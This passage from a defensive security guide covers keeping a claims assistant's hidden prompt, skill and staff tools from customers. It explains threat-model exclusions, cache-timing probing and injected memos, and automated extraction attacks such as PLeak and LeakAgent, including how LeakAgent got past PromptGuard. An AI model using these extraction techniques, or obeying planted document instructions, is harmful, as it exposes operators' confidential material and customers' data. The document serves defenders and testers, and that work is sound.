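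2. It looks up her role and selects the matching list, with four tools for customers and six for staff.
3. It builds the model's context from that list and leaves out any prompt text or skill that describes the staff tools.
4. When the model returns a tool call, the server checks that this user may use that tool with those values.

The last step is still necessary because a customer could guess the name `override_claim`, and a model can write a call to a tool that isn't on its list. Mellafe Zuvic also distinguishes exposing a tool from authorising a call.

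This adds little processing. All customers still share one list, so the provider can reuse its processing of the opening text across their requests. Staff requests use a second opening text. A separate list for every customer would prevent most of that reuse.

The definitions could still get into customer sessions in other ways. If a member of staff starts a conversation and the customer continues it, the earlier messages may contain a staff tool call. An error message may include a staff tool's name. The server might also load all six tools when it can't find the user's role, so it should load none in that case. To check for these leaks, the insurer can save complete requests from customer sessions and search them for the staff tools' names, parameters and descriptions. This check doesn't require an attack or depend on the model's behaviour.

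A customer may still guess that an override needs a reason code, and the model's reply may agree with her. That agreement is not evidence that she is right, because the model has no definition to compare with her guess.

### What stays exposed

The customer can still extract the four customer definitions, which the insurer has agreed to disclose. She can also extract the water-damage skill whenever the assistant loads it, and the system prompt, which includes the approval rule until the insurer moves it to the server. She can learn as much from her claim decisions as before. Removing the staff definitions doesn't affect copies that customers have already made, so the claims department still needs a way to verify callers who say they are colleagues.

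### Five families of defence

The model needs access to the skill, so the insurer may want to protect the skill with more than an instruction. Yang and colleagues compared several methods on LeakBench, their benchmark of 50 system prompts. A language model scored the leakage from 1 (least) to 10 (most). The ranges below cover three open models, or two for prompt obfuscation, which didn't work with the third.

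| Defence | Mechanism | Access needed | Attacker in the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction | Tells the model not to disclose the prompt | Permission to edit the prompt | LeakBench: 200 fixed requests per model | Leakage 4.73–6.14 |
| PromptKeeper | Tests whether an answer depends on the prompt, and replaces suspicious answers with ones generated from a dummy prompt | The prompt, token probabilities and control over generation | Jiang and colleagues: 16 extraction requests, and ordinary questions whose answers output2prompt analysed. LeakBench: the fixed requests | Close to a model without the prompt in its developers' tests, leakage 2.53–5.85 on LeakBench |
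| ProxyPrompt | Replaces the prompt with an optimised numerical version | The model's weights, and the ability to insert vectors as a prompt | Absent from the tests by Yang and colleagues and in *Just Ask* | No score comparable with the others |
| Prompt obfuscation | Replaces the prompt with vectors that produce similar answers but don't correspond to readable text | The model's weights, and the ability to insert vectors as a prompt | LeakBench: the fixed requests, then a program that adapted to the answers | Leakage 1.12–1.14 with the fixed requests |
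| SysVec | Encodes the prompt as vectors inside the model | Access to the model's intermediate layers | LeakBench: the fixed requests, then a program that adapted to the answers | Leakage 1.08–1.95 with the fixed requests |

The methods that remove the readable prompt leaked least, but they made the assistant worse at its job. On Llama 3.1 8B, response quality was 7.64 out of 10 with a secrecy instruction, 5.34 with prompt obfuscation and 4.36 with SysVec. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes training the replacement to match the original's answers on a set of examples. Yang and colleagues argue that such examples can't cover everything a complex prompt does. For a claims assistant, the missing cases could be unusual losses that took the skill's authors months to work out. AREA, which keeps the original text, scored 7.13 for quality and 1.40 for leakage, though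 these figures come from its developers.

PromptKeeper's results varied most between tests. In its developers' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, extraction requests produced text with a similarity of 73.1 to the prompt, compared with 91.0 without a defence and 73.2 when the model had no prompt. On LeakBench, the same model scored 5.85 for leakage with PromptKeeper, only slightly better than the 6.14 with a secrecy instruction. The two studies used different prompts and requests, so an operator who read only one could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

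One of Jiang and colleagues' experiments is useful whichever defence the insurer chooses. Their hidden prompt limited emails to 100 words, and an attacker asked the model to repeat sentences containing guesses at the limit. A version of PromptKeeper that blocked suspicious answers did so only when the guess was near 100, which revealed the limit. The normal version replaced suspicious answers with new ones generated from the dummy prompt, so it repeated the sentence for every guess.

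If PromptKeeper replaced an answer about a real claim at the insurer, the customer could receive wrong information, because the dummy prompt doesn't contain the instructions for handling claims. The server would have to make the decision separately and insert it into the new answer.

All five methods protect the prompt's wording, but none hides how the assistant behaves. ProxyPrompt, prompt obfuscation and SysVec are supposed to preserve that behaviour. If one did so perfectly, a customer could still find the approval limit with eight claims, or copy much of the skill from the results of ordinary tasks. PromptKeeper can sometimes suppress behaviour that depends on the prompt, but then the customer loses the service the prompt was meant to provide.

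If the insurer rents its model through an API that accepts only text, it can use the secrecy instruction but not the three methods that replace the prompt. PromptKeeper needs token probabilities that many providers don't supply. The insurer still controls which text enters each customer's context, and leaving the staff definitions out protects them better than any of the five methods could.

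## What to leave out of scope, including compromised hosts

Some attackers can read the hidden text without talking to the assistant, so no defence built around the conversation can stop them. The insurer can leave these attackers out of its threat model, as long as doing so doesn't also exclude attacks that an ordinary customer could carry out.

### Why a compromised host is out of scope

A host is a computer that runs part of the service. The insurer's server stores the system prompt on disk and loads it into memory whenever it builds a request. An intruder with administrator control of that server can open the file or copy the outgoing request. Secrecy instructions and output filters can't prevent this, because the intruder never queries the model. They also can't protect the prompt from an intruder on the model provider's machines, which must have the text in readable form, or in any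 logging service that stores complete requests.

Researchers word this exclusion in different ways. *AgentTriage* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs security incidents from the records of AI agents. It assumes the attacker can't compromise the host operating system, the model provider, the local services or the Docker daemon, a program that runs software in isolated containers. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) compares an agent's stated reasons for a tool call with facts the server holds. It excludes a "fully compromised enforcement process", colluding administrators, a compromised source of facts and malicious code inside an authorised tool.

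Nayan and colleagues exclude compromised infrastructure, assuming that nobody has broken into the components AdvGuard relies on, from the gateway to the prompt storage. None of the three papers relies on the language model to enforce security. This is sensible because a customer can influence the model by talking to it but can't influence the operating system that way.

The exclusion should describe the access an attacker starts with, not the result of the attack. Suppose the insurer excluded "any attack that reads files on the server". That would rule out a customer who had the assistant open the water-damage skill through a poorly restricted `read_document` tool, even though every customer can use that tool. Excluding "attackers with administrator control of the server" would keep this customer in scope while still ruling out an intruder who has taken over the host.

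### How Anthropic applied the exclusion to ToolJack

Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Desktop, an Anthropic application that can operate the user's Chrome browser through an extension. The attack starts with a program that already runs under the victim's login and copies her session token. The attacker uses the token to take the extension's place and answer Claude's requests to the browser. In one test, the victim had four tabs open, but Claude reported only two, both invented by the attacker.

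According to Preamble, Anthropic classed the report as "Informative" because an attack that needs such a program falls outside Anthropic's threat model. Anyone who can run such a program can already record the victim's keystrokes and open their files. Preamble calls this position reasonable. An outsider with only a Claude account can't start the attack.

However, the token also worked for the extension on every other device signed in to the same account, so one infected laptop could expose the browser on a computer that nobody had broken into. Excluding the first step of an attack from scope doesn't justify leaving the later steps easy. Preamble recommends binding each token to one device, which would limit the damage.

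### A test for fair exclusions

An exclusion is fair if the attacker in the threat model couldn't carry out the excluded attack with her ordinary account. The table applies this test to the exclusions in AdvGuard's threat model and to insiders.

| Excluded attack | Could the insurer's customer do it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over the server | No | Sound |
| Misusing staff access | No, unless she also works there | Sound |
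| Using the model's weights | No, if the provider keeps them private | Sound for a closed model |
| Continuing in a new session | Yes, with one click | Hides a free attack |
| Using several accounts | Yes, with the help of relatives or friends | Hides a cheap attack |
| Putting the request in a document | Yes, by attaching an invoice | Hides a free attack |
| Timing the replies | Yes, with a simple script | Hides a cheap attack |
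| Probing a shared cache | Only with an account at the model provider or a reseller | Depends on the provider |

Nayan and colleagues openly state the limits of their study, and those limits are reasonable for research, but an operator that adopts AdvGuard has to deal with the excluded attacks some other way.

### New sessions

AdvGuard trusts the way messages are sorted into sessions, which is a weak point. If the insurer treats each conversation as a session, a customer can separate her new messages from her earlier ones by starting a new conversation. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that AdvGuard's periodic resets may also allow slow attacks.

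Storing the history doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) built two sets of 54 scenarios that mix harmless traffic with attacks spread over many sessions. In the harder set, a program had softened the wording to make individual messages look less suspicious. A language model that judged each session separately detected about half the share of attacks in the harder set that it did in the easier one. So did a model that read the complete log, even though the log easily fit in its context window. Detection held up on both sets only when the model received a running selection of the 50 most telling messages.

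This evidence is preliminary, since Azarafrooz used one family of models and untuned instructions, and the scenarios cover many attacks besides prompt extraction. But it suggests that the insurer should select suspicious messages as they arrive instead of searching a long log later. The insurer should store the selected messages by account and keep them as long as the hidden text stays the same.

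### Cooperating accounts

Nayan and colleagues argue that spreading an attack over several identities requires more messages and makes the answers harder to combine, but they didn't test this. The argument is weak for an attacker who collects fragments. The insurer's skill has 40 paragraphs, and its filter stops each account after five. Eight people could collect all 40 between them without any account exceeding the limit, and they would need no more messages than one person would.

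Large groups of accounts do exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accounts collected answers, not hidden prompts, to train other models. They averaged about 670 exchanges each, below the insurer's limit of 1,000 messages in 30 days. One network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

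*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether an operator can find such groups from their messages alone. Khilar added 50 cooperating accounts to real chat traffic. Monitors that checked one account at a time caught almost none of the campaigns. A monitor that compared accounts caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, and campaigns padded with ordinary questions in 50–96%. However, the cooperating accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts in each sample. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no monitor that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use.

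Three friends make up 0.006% of 50,000 policyholders, so the insurer can't expect to find them by reading messages. Payment details, addresses and devices are better evidence, and Anthropic used this kind of data to trace the campaigns. But the three friends could still look unrelated if they live apart and pay separately.

The threat model should therefore assume the attacker has a few accounts, say three, and exclude larger groups because each additional account requires buying another policy. A limit of five paragraphs per account would allow three accounts a total of 15, so the insurer lowers the limit to two, for a total of six. If each message has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of disclosing the approval amount, an attacker who uses the full monthly allowance on every account has a 95% chance of learning it with three accounts and a 63% chance with one.

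### Reply times and shared caches

A side channel is a signal that a system produces in addition to its answers. Nayan and colleagues exclude all side channels, but a customer can measure some of them, such as the time a reply takes, though not others, such as the server's power consumption.

Reply times could reveal which filter produced a uniform refusal. A request filter can refuse within milliseconds, while an output filter must wait for the model to write something. A customer who receives the standard refusal after several seconds could infer that the model had produced protected text. The server should delay quick refusals until they take about as long as the slow ones.

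The cache in which a provider keeps processed opening text for reuse creates a different timing signal. If the provider's customers share it, an attacker can test guesses about someone else's prompt:

1. The insurer's request leaves its processed opening text in the cache.
2. The attacker sends the provider the part of that text she already knows, followed by a guess at the next word.
3. If the guess is right, the provider can reuse more of its earlier work, and the first word of the reply arrives sooner.
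4. She adds the correct word to the known part and continues.

A customer can't do this to the system prompt through the insurer's chat. The server puts the full prompt before everything she writes, so her guess can't affect how much of the prompt matches. She needs an account with the same provider or a reseller. Anyone can usually buy one, and the insurer's message limits don't apply there.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) found caching at 8 of 17 providers in audits from September and October 2024, and 7 of the 8 shared the cache among all their customers. By the time of *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), most providers had separated their caches by account or organisation. In November and December 2025, Fahey tested three of them directly and through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers. OpenRouter normally uses its own credentials for all its customers,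 so a provider can't tell those customers apart.

| Route between two different accounts | Groq | Fireworks | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to the provider | No sharing found | No sharing found | No sharing found |
| Through OpenRouter, with its credentials | 100% cache hits | First word about 42 ms sooner on average | 4.8% cache hits |
| Through OpenRouter, with each customer's own credentials | No sharing found | No sharing found | No sharing found |

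For Groq and OpenAI, the evidence came from usage data in the responses, so an attacker wouldn't even have needed to measure the time.

Fahey showed that accounts shared a cache, but he didn't reconstruct anyone's prompt. His test prompts had 4,096 tokens, and the simulated attacker already knew the first 3,891. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the practical risk depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load on the system and the hardware. The insurer's prompt is shorter, so a correct guess would probably save less processing time and be harder for the attacker to detect.

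Separate caches prevent this attack but slow the service down. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that separation increased the median time to the first token by about 45% for harmless traffic on one mid-sized model. Their alternative keeps the shared cache and detects when many different continuations of the same text arrive, as happens with guessing. It then delays replies so that a cache hit looks like a miss. In their tests, three known attacks did little better than random guessing. Yan and Zhang don't claim to hide what the first few guesses reveal, and they exclude other signals, such as the number of tokens in a reply.

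The insurer can exclude cache probing if it uses its own credentials with a provider that separates caches by organisation. It can check the separation as Fahey did, by sending a long random text from one organisation's account and the same opening from another's.

### Requests inside documents

Nayan and colleagues also exclude attacks that reach the model only through documents or tools. The insurer's customer can attach an invoice, so she can put her extraction request there, where a filter that reads only chat messages would miss it.

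Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, draw a better boundary for the insurer. They exclude compromise of the host, the model's weights and the provider account, but they let the attacker influence documents the model reads. In their experiment, a memo claimed that a tool call had to include certain personal details. The models put protected details into the call's arguments in 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions, depending on the model. They did so even in 40 of the 90 sessions whose instructions restricted disclosure.

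The details were invented personal data rather than hidden instructions, and the researchers put the memo directly in the prompt instead of attaching a file. The result still gives the insurer another reason to filter what the assistant writes into the claim file. The server should also run the request filter on text from attachments and count each attachment as a message.

The insurer can exclude instructions planted by a third party from the extraction threat model as long as none of the tools can send text to an outsider. A dishonest repairer could hide an extraction request in an invoice that a customer later attaches, but the answer would go to the customer. The insurer still needs a separate threat model for injection.

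### Insiders and model weights

An employee who maintains the system prompt can read it without extracting anything. The insurer should limit and log this access, but it can fairly leave insiders out of a security claim about customers. If an employee is also a customer, the claim doesn't cover what she learned at work.

A threat model can reasonably exclude access to the model's weights if the provider keeps them private. But if the insurer uses an open model, anyone can download the weights and use them to tune an extraction request on their own computer, even though the weights don't contain the insurer's prompt. AdvGuard's tests used four models with public weights, so a real attacker on those models could have had the weights too. An operator that uses an open model should therefore test against requests tuned on that model.

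### When the host belongs to the user

Excluding compromised hosts makes sense only if the operator controls the host. A desktop or command-line agent runs on the user's own computer, and sometimes the program contains the system prompt and sends it with every request. The user can then read the prompt in the program's files, in memory or in the outgoing request before encryption. She needs only the product she already has, so the exclusion isn't justified in this case, and the operator can't claim that the prompt is secret from her.

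In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a source map in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code. A source map translates compressed code back into readable source. *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the researcher Chaofan Shou found it on a public software registry, and that copies of the code spread within hours. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the leak exposed over 512,000 lines, and that users had copied the repository more than 40,000 times by the time Anthropic withdrew the package.

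The mistake made the code much easier to read, but the program was already on its users' computers. Scrambling code is a reasonable way to slow people down, but it can't keep instructions secret on a user's machine, because the program has to unscramble them before sending them to the model. Encryption has the same limit if the program holds the key.

Suppose the insurer offers repair firms a desktop version of its assistant that stores the water-damage skill in a local folder. Any firm can open the folder, and if one publishes the contents, the skill is no longer secret in the hosted version either. To keep the skill secret, the insurer must leave it on the server, and the desktop program must send only the details of the claim. Repair firms can then extract the skill only through conversation, as customers do. If the skill has to be on the firms' computers, the insurer can rely only on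 contracts and copyright to protect it.

A desktop product can still protect its users from other people. In ToolJack, an intruder attacked the computer's owner, so it was fair for Anthropic to exclude the attack from scope. But when a prompt is stored locally, the computer's owner is the person the operator wants to keep from reading it.

### Naming a control for each exclusion

An attack excluded from the threat model can still happen, so each exclusion should name the control that stops it. For side channels, the exclusion could read "The provider separates caches by organisation, and our platform team tests this twice a year", which identifies the control and the people who check it. Writing only "Side channels are out of scope" would give nobody anything to do. If there is no adequate control, the threat model should record that the insurer accepts the risk.

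### The complete threat model for the claims assistant

The model below covers the hosted chat. It assumes the server no longer sends staff tool definitions to customers, but the approval amount is still in the prompt.

The claim is that if the trusted components work as designed, the attacker can't use the assistant to cause any of the leaks listed under the success criterion.

| Part | Statement |
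|---|---|
| Assets | The automatic approval amount, the definitions of the two staff tools and the water-damage skill. The insurer accepts disclosure of the customer tools, the refusal instructions and the rule that only staff may override decisions. |
| Success criterion | A leak occurs if the assistant states the amount, confirms a correct guess or lets the attacker narrow it down further than her claim decisions do. It also occurs if she learns a staff tool's parameters more reliably than someone guessing without the assistant, or recovers more than six of the skill's 40 paragraphs. Any wording, language or encoding counts, and the insurer adds up fragments from all her accounts. |
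| Access | A customer with up to three accounts, each for a separate policy. She can automate messages, attach documents and alter her browser's requests. She can use the four customer tools, none of which reads configuration, skills, logs or other customers' records. She can't add tools or switch skills on or off. She knows the model and the defence's design, but not the protected text or planted strings. She sees final answers, uniform refusals, reply times and her claim files. She doesn't see tool calls, raw results, token probabilities, reasoning or a matched run without the hidden context. |
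| Budget | For each account, 25 messages per conversation, 100 a day and 1,000 in any 30 days. Regenerated answers and attachments count as messages. Each policy gets six automatic claim decisions a year, after which a person decides. |
| Questioning methods | She may guess, presuppose or misstate hidden content, claim any role and repeat refused requests. She may ask for answers in any form, put requests in attachments and adapt to every reply. She may combine answers, refusals, reply times and decisions across conversations and accounts for as long as the hidden text stays the same. |
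| Trusted components | The login service, the gateway and its limits, the code that builds requests and authorises tool calls, the filters and refusal component, the records kept for each account, the storage of the prompt and skill, and the model provider's systems. The insurer doesn't trust the model to keep secrets or the customer's browser to send unaltered requests. |

| Exclusion | Control that covers it |
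|---|---|
| Control of the insurer's or provider's servers | Security updates, restricted administrator access and regular intrusion tests, plus the provider's security obligations under its contract |
| Staff who misuse their access | Individual permissions and a log of who opens the prompt or skill |
| More than three cooperating accounts | One account per policy, and checks for shared payment details, addresses and devices |
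| Cache probing from outside the insurer | The insurer's own credentials, separate caches for each organisation and a two-account test twice a year |
| Instructions planted by third parties | Tools that write only to the customer's own claim, and a separate threat model for injection |
| Access to the model's weights | A closed model, or tests with requests tuned on the public weights if the insurer changes to an open one |
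| An approval limit worked out from claim decisions | The yearly cap, no decisions on drafts, random checks of small claims and a search of claims records for amounts that close in on the limit |
| A copy of the skill's behaviour built from ordinary results | Message limits and a ban on copying in the terms of use, with the remaining risk accepted by the head of claims |

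## Testing a defence against the stated attacker

A test of the claims assistant should give testers the access that the threat model grants the attacker, and score results by the threat model's definition of a leak. Testers will miss leaks if they have less access than a customer, and will find leaks that no customer could cause if they have more.

### One test group for each capability

| Capability in the threat model | What the testers do | Result that counts as a leak |
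|---|---|---|
| Ask directly and insist | Request the hidden text and repeat refused requests | Any protected fact in the reply |
| Ask leading questions | Propose right and wrong approval amounts in equal numbers | Replies that differ between right and wrong guesses |
| Choose the form of the answer | Ask for translations, summaries and encoded text | A protected fact that the testers can recover |
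| Attach documents | Put the same requests into invoices | The same, in the chat or in the claim file |
| Alter browser requests | Change the message data and call tools directly | Access to configuration, skills, logs or another customer's records |
| Measure reply times | Guess from the delay whether a filter blocked an answer | Guesses that beat chance |
| Combine answers | Pool replies from three accounts over many conversations | More than six paragraphs of the skill, or a narrower range for the approval amount than claim decisions give |
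| Use everything together | Run a complete attack within the full budget, knowing the defence's design | Any of the above |

The insurer should write down the scoring rule before anyone reads an answer. Otherwise, staff who see a half-correct description of the approval rule may persuade themselves that the leak was harmless. Scorers need the protected text and the complete logs, but testers should see only what a customer sees.

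The testers also send the same requests to an undefended copy, which has the same model and prompt but no secrecy instruction, filters or refusal component. If this copy doesn't leak either, the attack was too weak to show whether the defence works. *LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports one such result, in which an older automated attack on an undefended Llama 3.1 8B model scored 0.084 for similarity to the true prompt, where a perfect copy would score about 1. *SEEK* (2026), a paper on stealing skills, notes that the extraction benchmark Raccoon measures leakage both with and without defences.

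For the staff tools, the insurer also searches saved requests for their definitions, which should no longer be there.

### Planted secrets as ground truth

Testers can plant a random string in the hidden text to tell a copied passage from an invented one.

Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in the Machine*, used such a string to measure confidentiality in AI agents. They call it a secret key and count a leak when

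s ⊆ aᵢ for some answer aᵢ

which means that the key s appears, character for character, in at least one message the attacker can see. The system prompt told each agent to keep confidential information secret. The researchers built ten agents from six open models and gave them email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage. They tested 20 arrangements of these tools, varying which one held the key and which one held the attacker's instructions.

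Each of the ten agents leaked under at least one of 14 kinds of attack. A plain request for the key succeeded in 1–7% of attempts on most models, but in 39% on Llama 3.1 70B. Adding defences cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7.

In that experiment, the attacker planted instructions in the tools' data, an attack that the insurer leaves to a separate threat model. Two smaller experiments are closer to the insurer's case because the attacker sent the request directly. In one, the key was in the system prompt and the model had no tools, and in the other, the model's only tool held the key.

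| Model | Key in the system prompt | Key in a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.4% | 63.0% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that tools make leaks more likely, but the requests also changed between the two experiments. With a tool, the attacker could ask the agent to open a file and report its contents. This is an ordinary task, which may explain part of the increase. The models date from 2024, so the insurer shouldn't expect the same rates from current models. It should still plant a string in the water-damage skill as well as in the system prompt, since the two may leak at different rates.

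The researchers also asked each model 100 harmless questions, such as whether it liked pineapple on pizza, and the key never appeared. This check matters because the keys in these tests had only four digits. At the insurer, four digits could match a year or a repair bill by chance, so a longer string would be safer. A different string in each piece of hidden text would also show which piece had leaked.

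The researchers excluded the roughly 10% of trials in the main experiment that ended in a tool error. That is reasonable, because a trial in which the agent fails to open a file doesn't show whether it would have revealed the contents. But a test report should state how many trials were excluded and whether the defence caused the errors. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers found that much of the protection from one filter, PromptGuard, came from blocking tool use altogether.

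### What a planted string cannot measure

Evertz and colleagues describe their test as a conservative lower bound because a system that can't protect a fixed string is unlikely to protect more complex information. But an assistant that never reveals the string may still leak in other ways.

| Leak | Why the string misses it | Test to add |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the skill | A random string has no synonyms | Someone who hasn't seen the skill answers questions about it from the transcripts |
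| Inventory of the tools | A customer can learn that a tool exists, and what it does, without seeing the string | Score the recovered description field by field, and subtract what an outsider would guess |
| Confirmed guess | Nobody would guess a random string | Propose right and wrong values of a real fact |
| Rule inferred from decisions | The decisions contain no hidden text | Change the rule at random between runs |

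The random rule works well for the approval amount. Before each run, the insurer loads one of 200 possible amounts into a test copy, and the tester has to name it at the end. Only the final guess counts, so it doesn't matter whether the assistant stated the amount, paraphrased it or confirmed it. A tester who learned nothing would be right once in 200 runs on average, and would make five correct guesses in 100 runs only about once in 6,000 such tests.

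For these runs, the testers submit no claims. In a second set, one group submits claims and questions the assistant, while another submits claims but sees only the decisions. If the first group finds the amount more often or with fewer claims, the assistant's replies are leaking information that the decisions don't provide.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test sends a fixed list of requests, often copied from earlier research. It is easy to repeat, so the insurer can run it after every change to the prompt. An adaptive test uses an attacker who knows the defence and revises her requests to get past it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. Those defences were against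 jailbreaks and prompt injection, so the figures may not carry over to extraction, but a static test of an extraction defence also leaves out attackers who adapt.

Software can do much of the searching. *PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents one of the first automated extraction attacks.

1. The attacker collects example system prompts and runs them on a model of her own.
2. A program changes the words of a request one at a time, using the model's internal gradients to predict which changes will make it repeat more of the example prompt. It starts with the first few words of the prompts and gradually extends the target to the whole text.
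3. The attacker sends several finished requests to the real service, compares the answers in pairs and keeps the longest passage that two of them share.

On 50 real applications on the Poe platform, one such request recovered the exact prompt in 42% of cases, and combining the answers to several raised this to 68%. The best set of handwritten requests recovered it in 20%.

LeakAgent, the method developed by Nie and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write extraction requests, and doesn't need the target's gradients. The reward depends on how closely the target's answer matches the true prompt, with a bonus for successful requests that differ from earlier ones. The researchers trained it on 88 prompts and tested it on 58 others.

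They also tried the finished requests on 12 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store, with and without PromptGuard screening each request.

| Attack | Successes without PromptGuard | Successes with PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| PLeak | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Handwritten requests | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| PromptFuzz (random rewriting) | 10 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| ReAct-Leak (a language model that revises its requests) | 11 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
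| LeakAgent | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

An operator who tested only the three methods in the middle would have called the filter perfect. LeakAgent had not trained against PromptGuard, but its requests were apparently different enough from the ones the filter recognised to get past it. The definition of success was generous, however. The true prompts were unknown, so people outside the research team judged whether the extracted text was related to the application.

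Both methods do most of their computation before contacting the service. PLeak's search took about two hours on one data-centre processor for models of seven billion parameters, and LeakAgent took four to six hours including its tests. The insurer's message limits don't apply to this stage, so its testers should practise without limit on a rented copy of the model, using invented claims prompts, and then attack the real assistant within those limits. During the real attack, they shouldn't be told how close an answer is to the true prompt, because a customer wouldn't know.

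Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard with two adaptive attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent. These are a much better test than a fixed list of attacks, but neither was designed to exploit the way AdvGuard works. A tester who knew that AdvGuard needs 30 linked messages before it classifies a group could keep changing the subject so that fewer messages are linked. Nasr and colleagues also recommend human attackers, because people still find tricks that automated search misses, so the insurer should test with both.

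### How much a clean result proves

Suppose 300 attempts produce no leak. With a leak chance of p per attempt, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all 300 extraction attempts in a test fail, the true success rate could still be about 1% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^200). A defence could therefore pass the test and still be likely to fail within days.

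The insurer's attacker has three accounts with 1,000 messages each, or 3,000 messages in 30 days.

| Attempts without a leak | Highest compatible rate | Chance of a leak in 3,000 messages at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| 175,000 | 1 in 58,000 | 5% |

These numbers are valid only if each attempt is a fresh sample of what an attacker might do. Sending ten requests 30 times each gives 300 attempts, but they test only ten different requests. Evertz and colleagues set the randomness of the model's answers almost to zero, so they would have learned little from exact repeats, but they drew each trial's system prompt from a pool of 2,000. The insurer has only one system prompt to test, so it should vary the requests and keep the randomness setting that customers get.

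Messages in an adaptive attack aren't independent either, because each builds on the last. The insurer can instead count complete campaigns, in which an attacker uses the full monthly budget on all three accounts and either gets a leak or doesn't. If 59 independent campaigns produce no leak, the chance of a leak per campaign is below 5% at 95% confidence. That takes up to 177,000 messages, which software can send to a test copy with a simulated clock to avoid the 30-day wait. The 5% limit applies only to attackers like the ones in the test, so if one program runs all 59 campaigns, the result is weak evidence about a person with a different idea.

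Some published scores can't go into these formulas. Nie and colleagues sent each request ten times and kept the best answer. Their score suits an attacker who can try repeatedly, but it doesn't give the chance of success per attempt.

### False alarms and honest customers

A detector with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. If B harmless messages and A real attempts arrive, and the detector flags a share f of the harmless ones and r of the real ones, the genuine share of its alerts is

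rA / (rA + fB)

Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 harmless messages and 100 real attempts in a month, and the detector catches every attempt. At a false-positive rate of 3.4%, the highest measured for AdvGuard, it also raises 3,400 false alarms. Only 100 of the 3,500 alerts, or 2.9%, are genuine. If each alert takes two minutes to check, staff spend about 117 hours a month on them and will probably start skipping some. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only half of the alerts would be genuine.

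The insurer could instead alert staff only when one account triggers three or more flags. Suppose the 100,000 harmless messages come from 10,000 customers who send ten each. If false flags were independent, only about 39 of these customers would trigger an alert. The real number would be higher, because someone with an unusual claim may ask several questions that resemble an attack. This rule would also miss an attacker who needs only one or two messages.

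If the detector blocks messages instead of reporting them, each false alarm leaves a customer without an answer. The test therefore needs honest questions that the detector could mistake for attacks. *Robust Critics* (2026), a study of defences against multi-turn attacks, requires that prompts for measuring excessive refusal be harmless but look harmful. For the insurer, these would be questions such as why a person is reviewing a claim, or whether a £750 repair exceeds a limit in the customer's policy. *TRACE* (2026) tests a defence on 2,327 harmless but sensitive prompts and seven kinds of multi-turn attack, two of which it left out of training.

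The insurer should count correct answers as well as refusals, because a defence can make an assistant worse without making it refuse. Nie and colleagues retrained their attacks against SecAlign, a method of training models to resist injected instructions, and every attack scored below 0.1. But SecAlign made the model worse at ordinary tasks, and the model sometimes failed to follow instructions at all.

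### Common faults in reported evaluations

An operator choosing a defence usually has to rely on somebody else's test. The following faults are easy to check for.

| Fault | How it shows | Consequence for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Short synthetic prompts | Average prompt length under a few hundred tokens, or prompts written by a language model | The test contains nothing like the water-damage skill |
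| Single turns | One message per attempt, with no conversation history | The result doesn't cover customers who insist or build up slowly |
| Text overlap as the only measure | Only exact match, ROUGE or similar scores | A paraphrase of the approval rule counts as a success for the defence |
| No tool definitions | The protected asset is "the system prompt", and the test models have no tools | The result says nothing about `override_claim` |
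| No count of refused honest questions | A leak rate without a false-positive rate | A defence that refuses everybody would get a perfect score |

Papers often list prompt length in a table of datasets. The offline tests by Hui and colleagues used prompts that averaged between 23 and 190 tokens, depending on the collection, and the Poe prompts averaged 97. The production prompts collected by Li and colleagues ran to 4,000 tokens or more. Tests on short prompts may overstate the risk of a complete copy, since less text is easier to repeat. They can also understate the risk of a partial leak, because a short role description may contain no rule or parameter worth stealing.

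Even automated attacks are often single-turn. PLeak combines several answers, but neither its requests nor LeakAgent's depend on earlier replies. *Just Ask* reports that multi-turn methods did 40% better than single-turn ones on defended models, so a defence that withstands both PLeak and LeakAgent could still fail in an ordinary conversation.

The verdict can depend on which measure is used. In the Poe test, a jailbreaking method adapted for extraction recovered only 18% of the prompts exactly, but its output had an average semantic similarity to them of 0.81. Reporting only the first figure would make the applications look fairly safe. But the second figure doesn't prove that the important facts leaked, so someone has to check the output for them.

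A general ability test doesn't replace a count of refused questions. Nie and colleagues measured the side effects of SecAlign and of their own defence on sentiment classification, reading comprehension and mathematics, but none of these tests would show that a claims assistant had stopped explaining its decisions.

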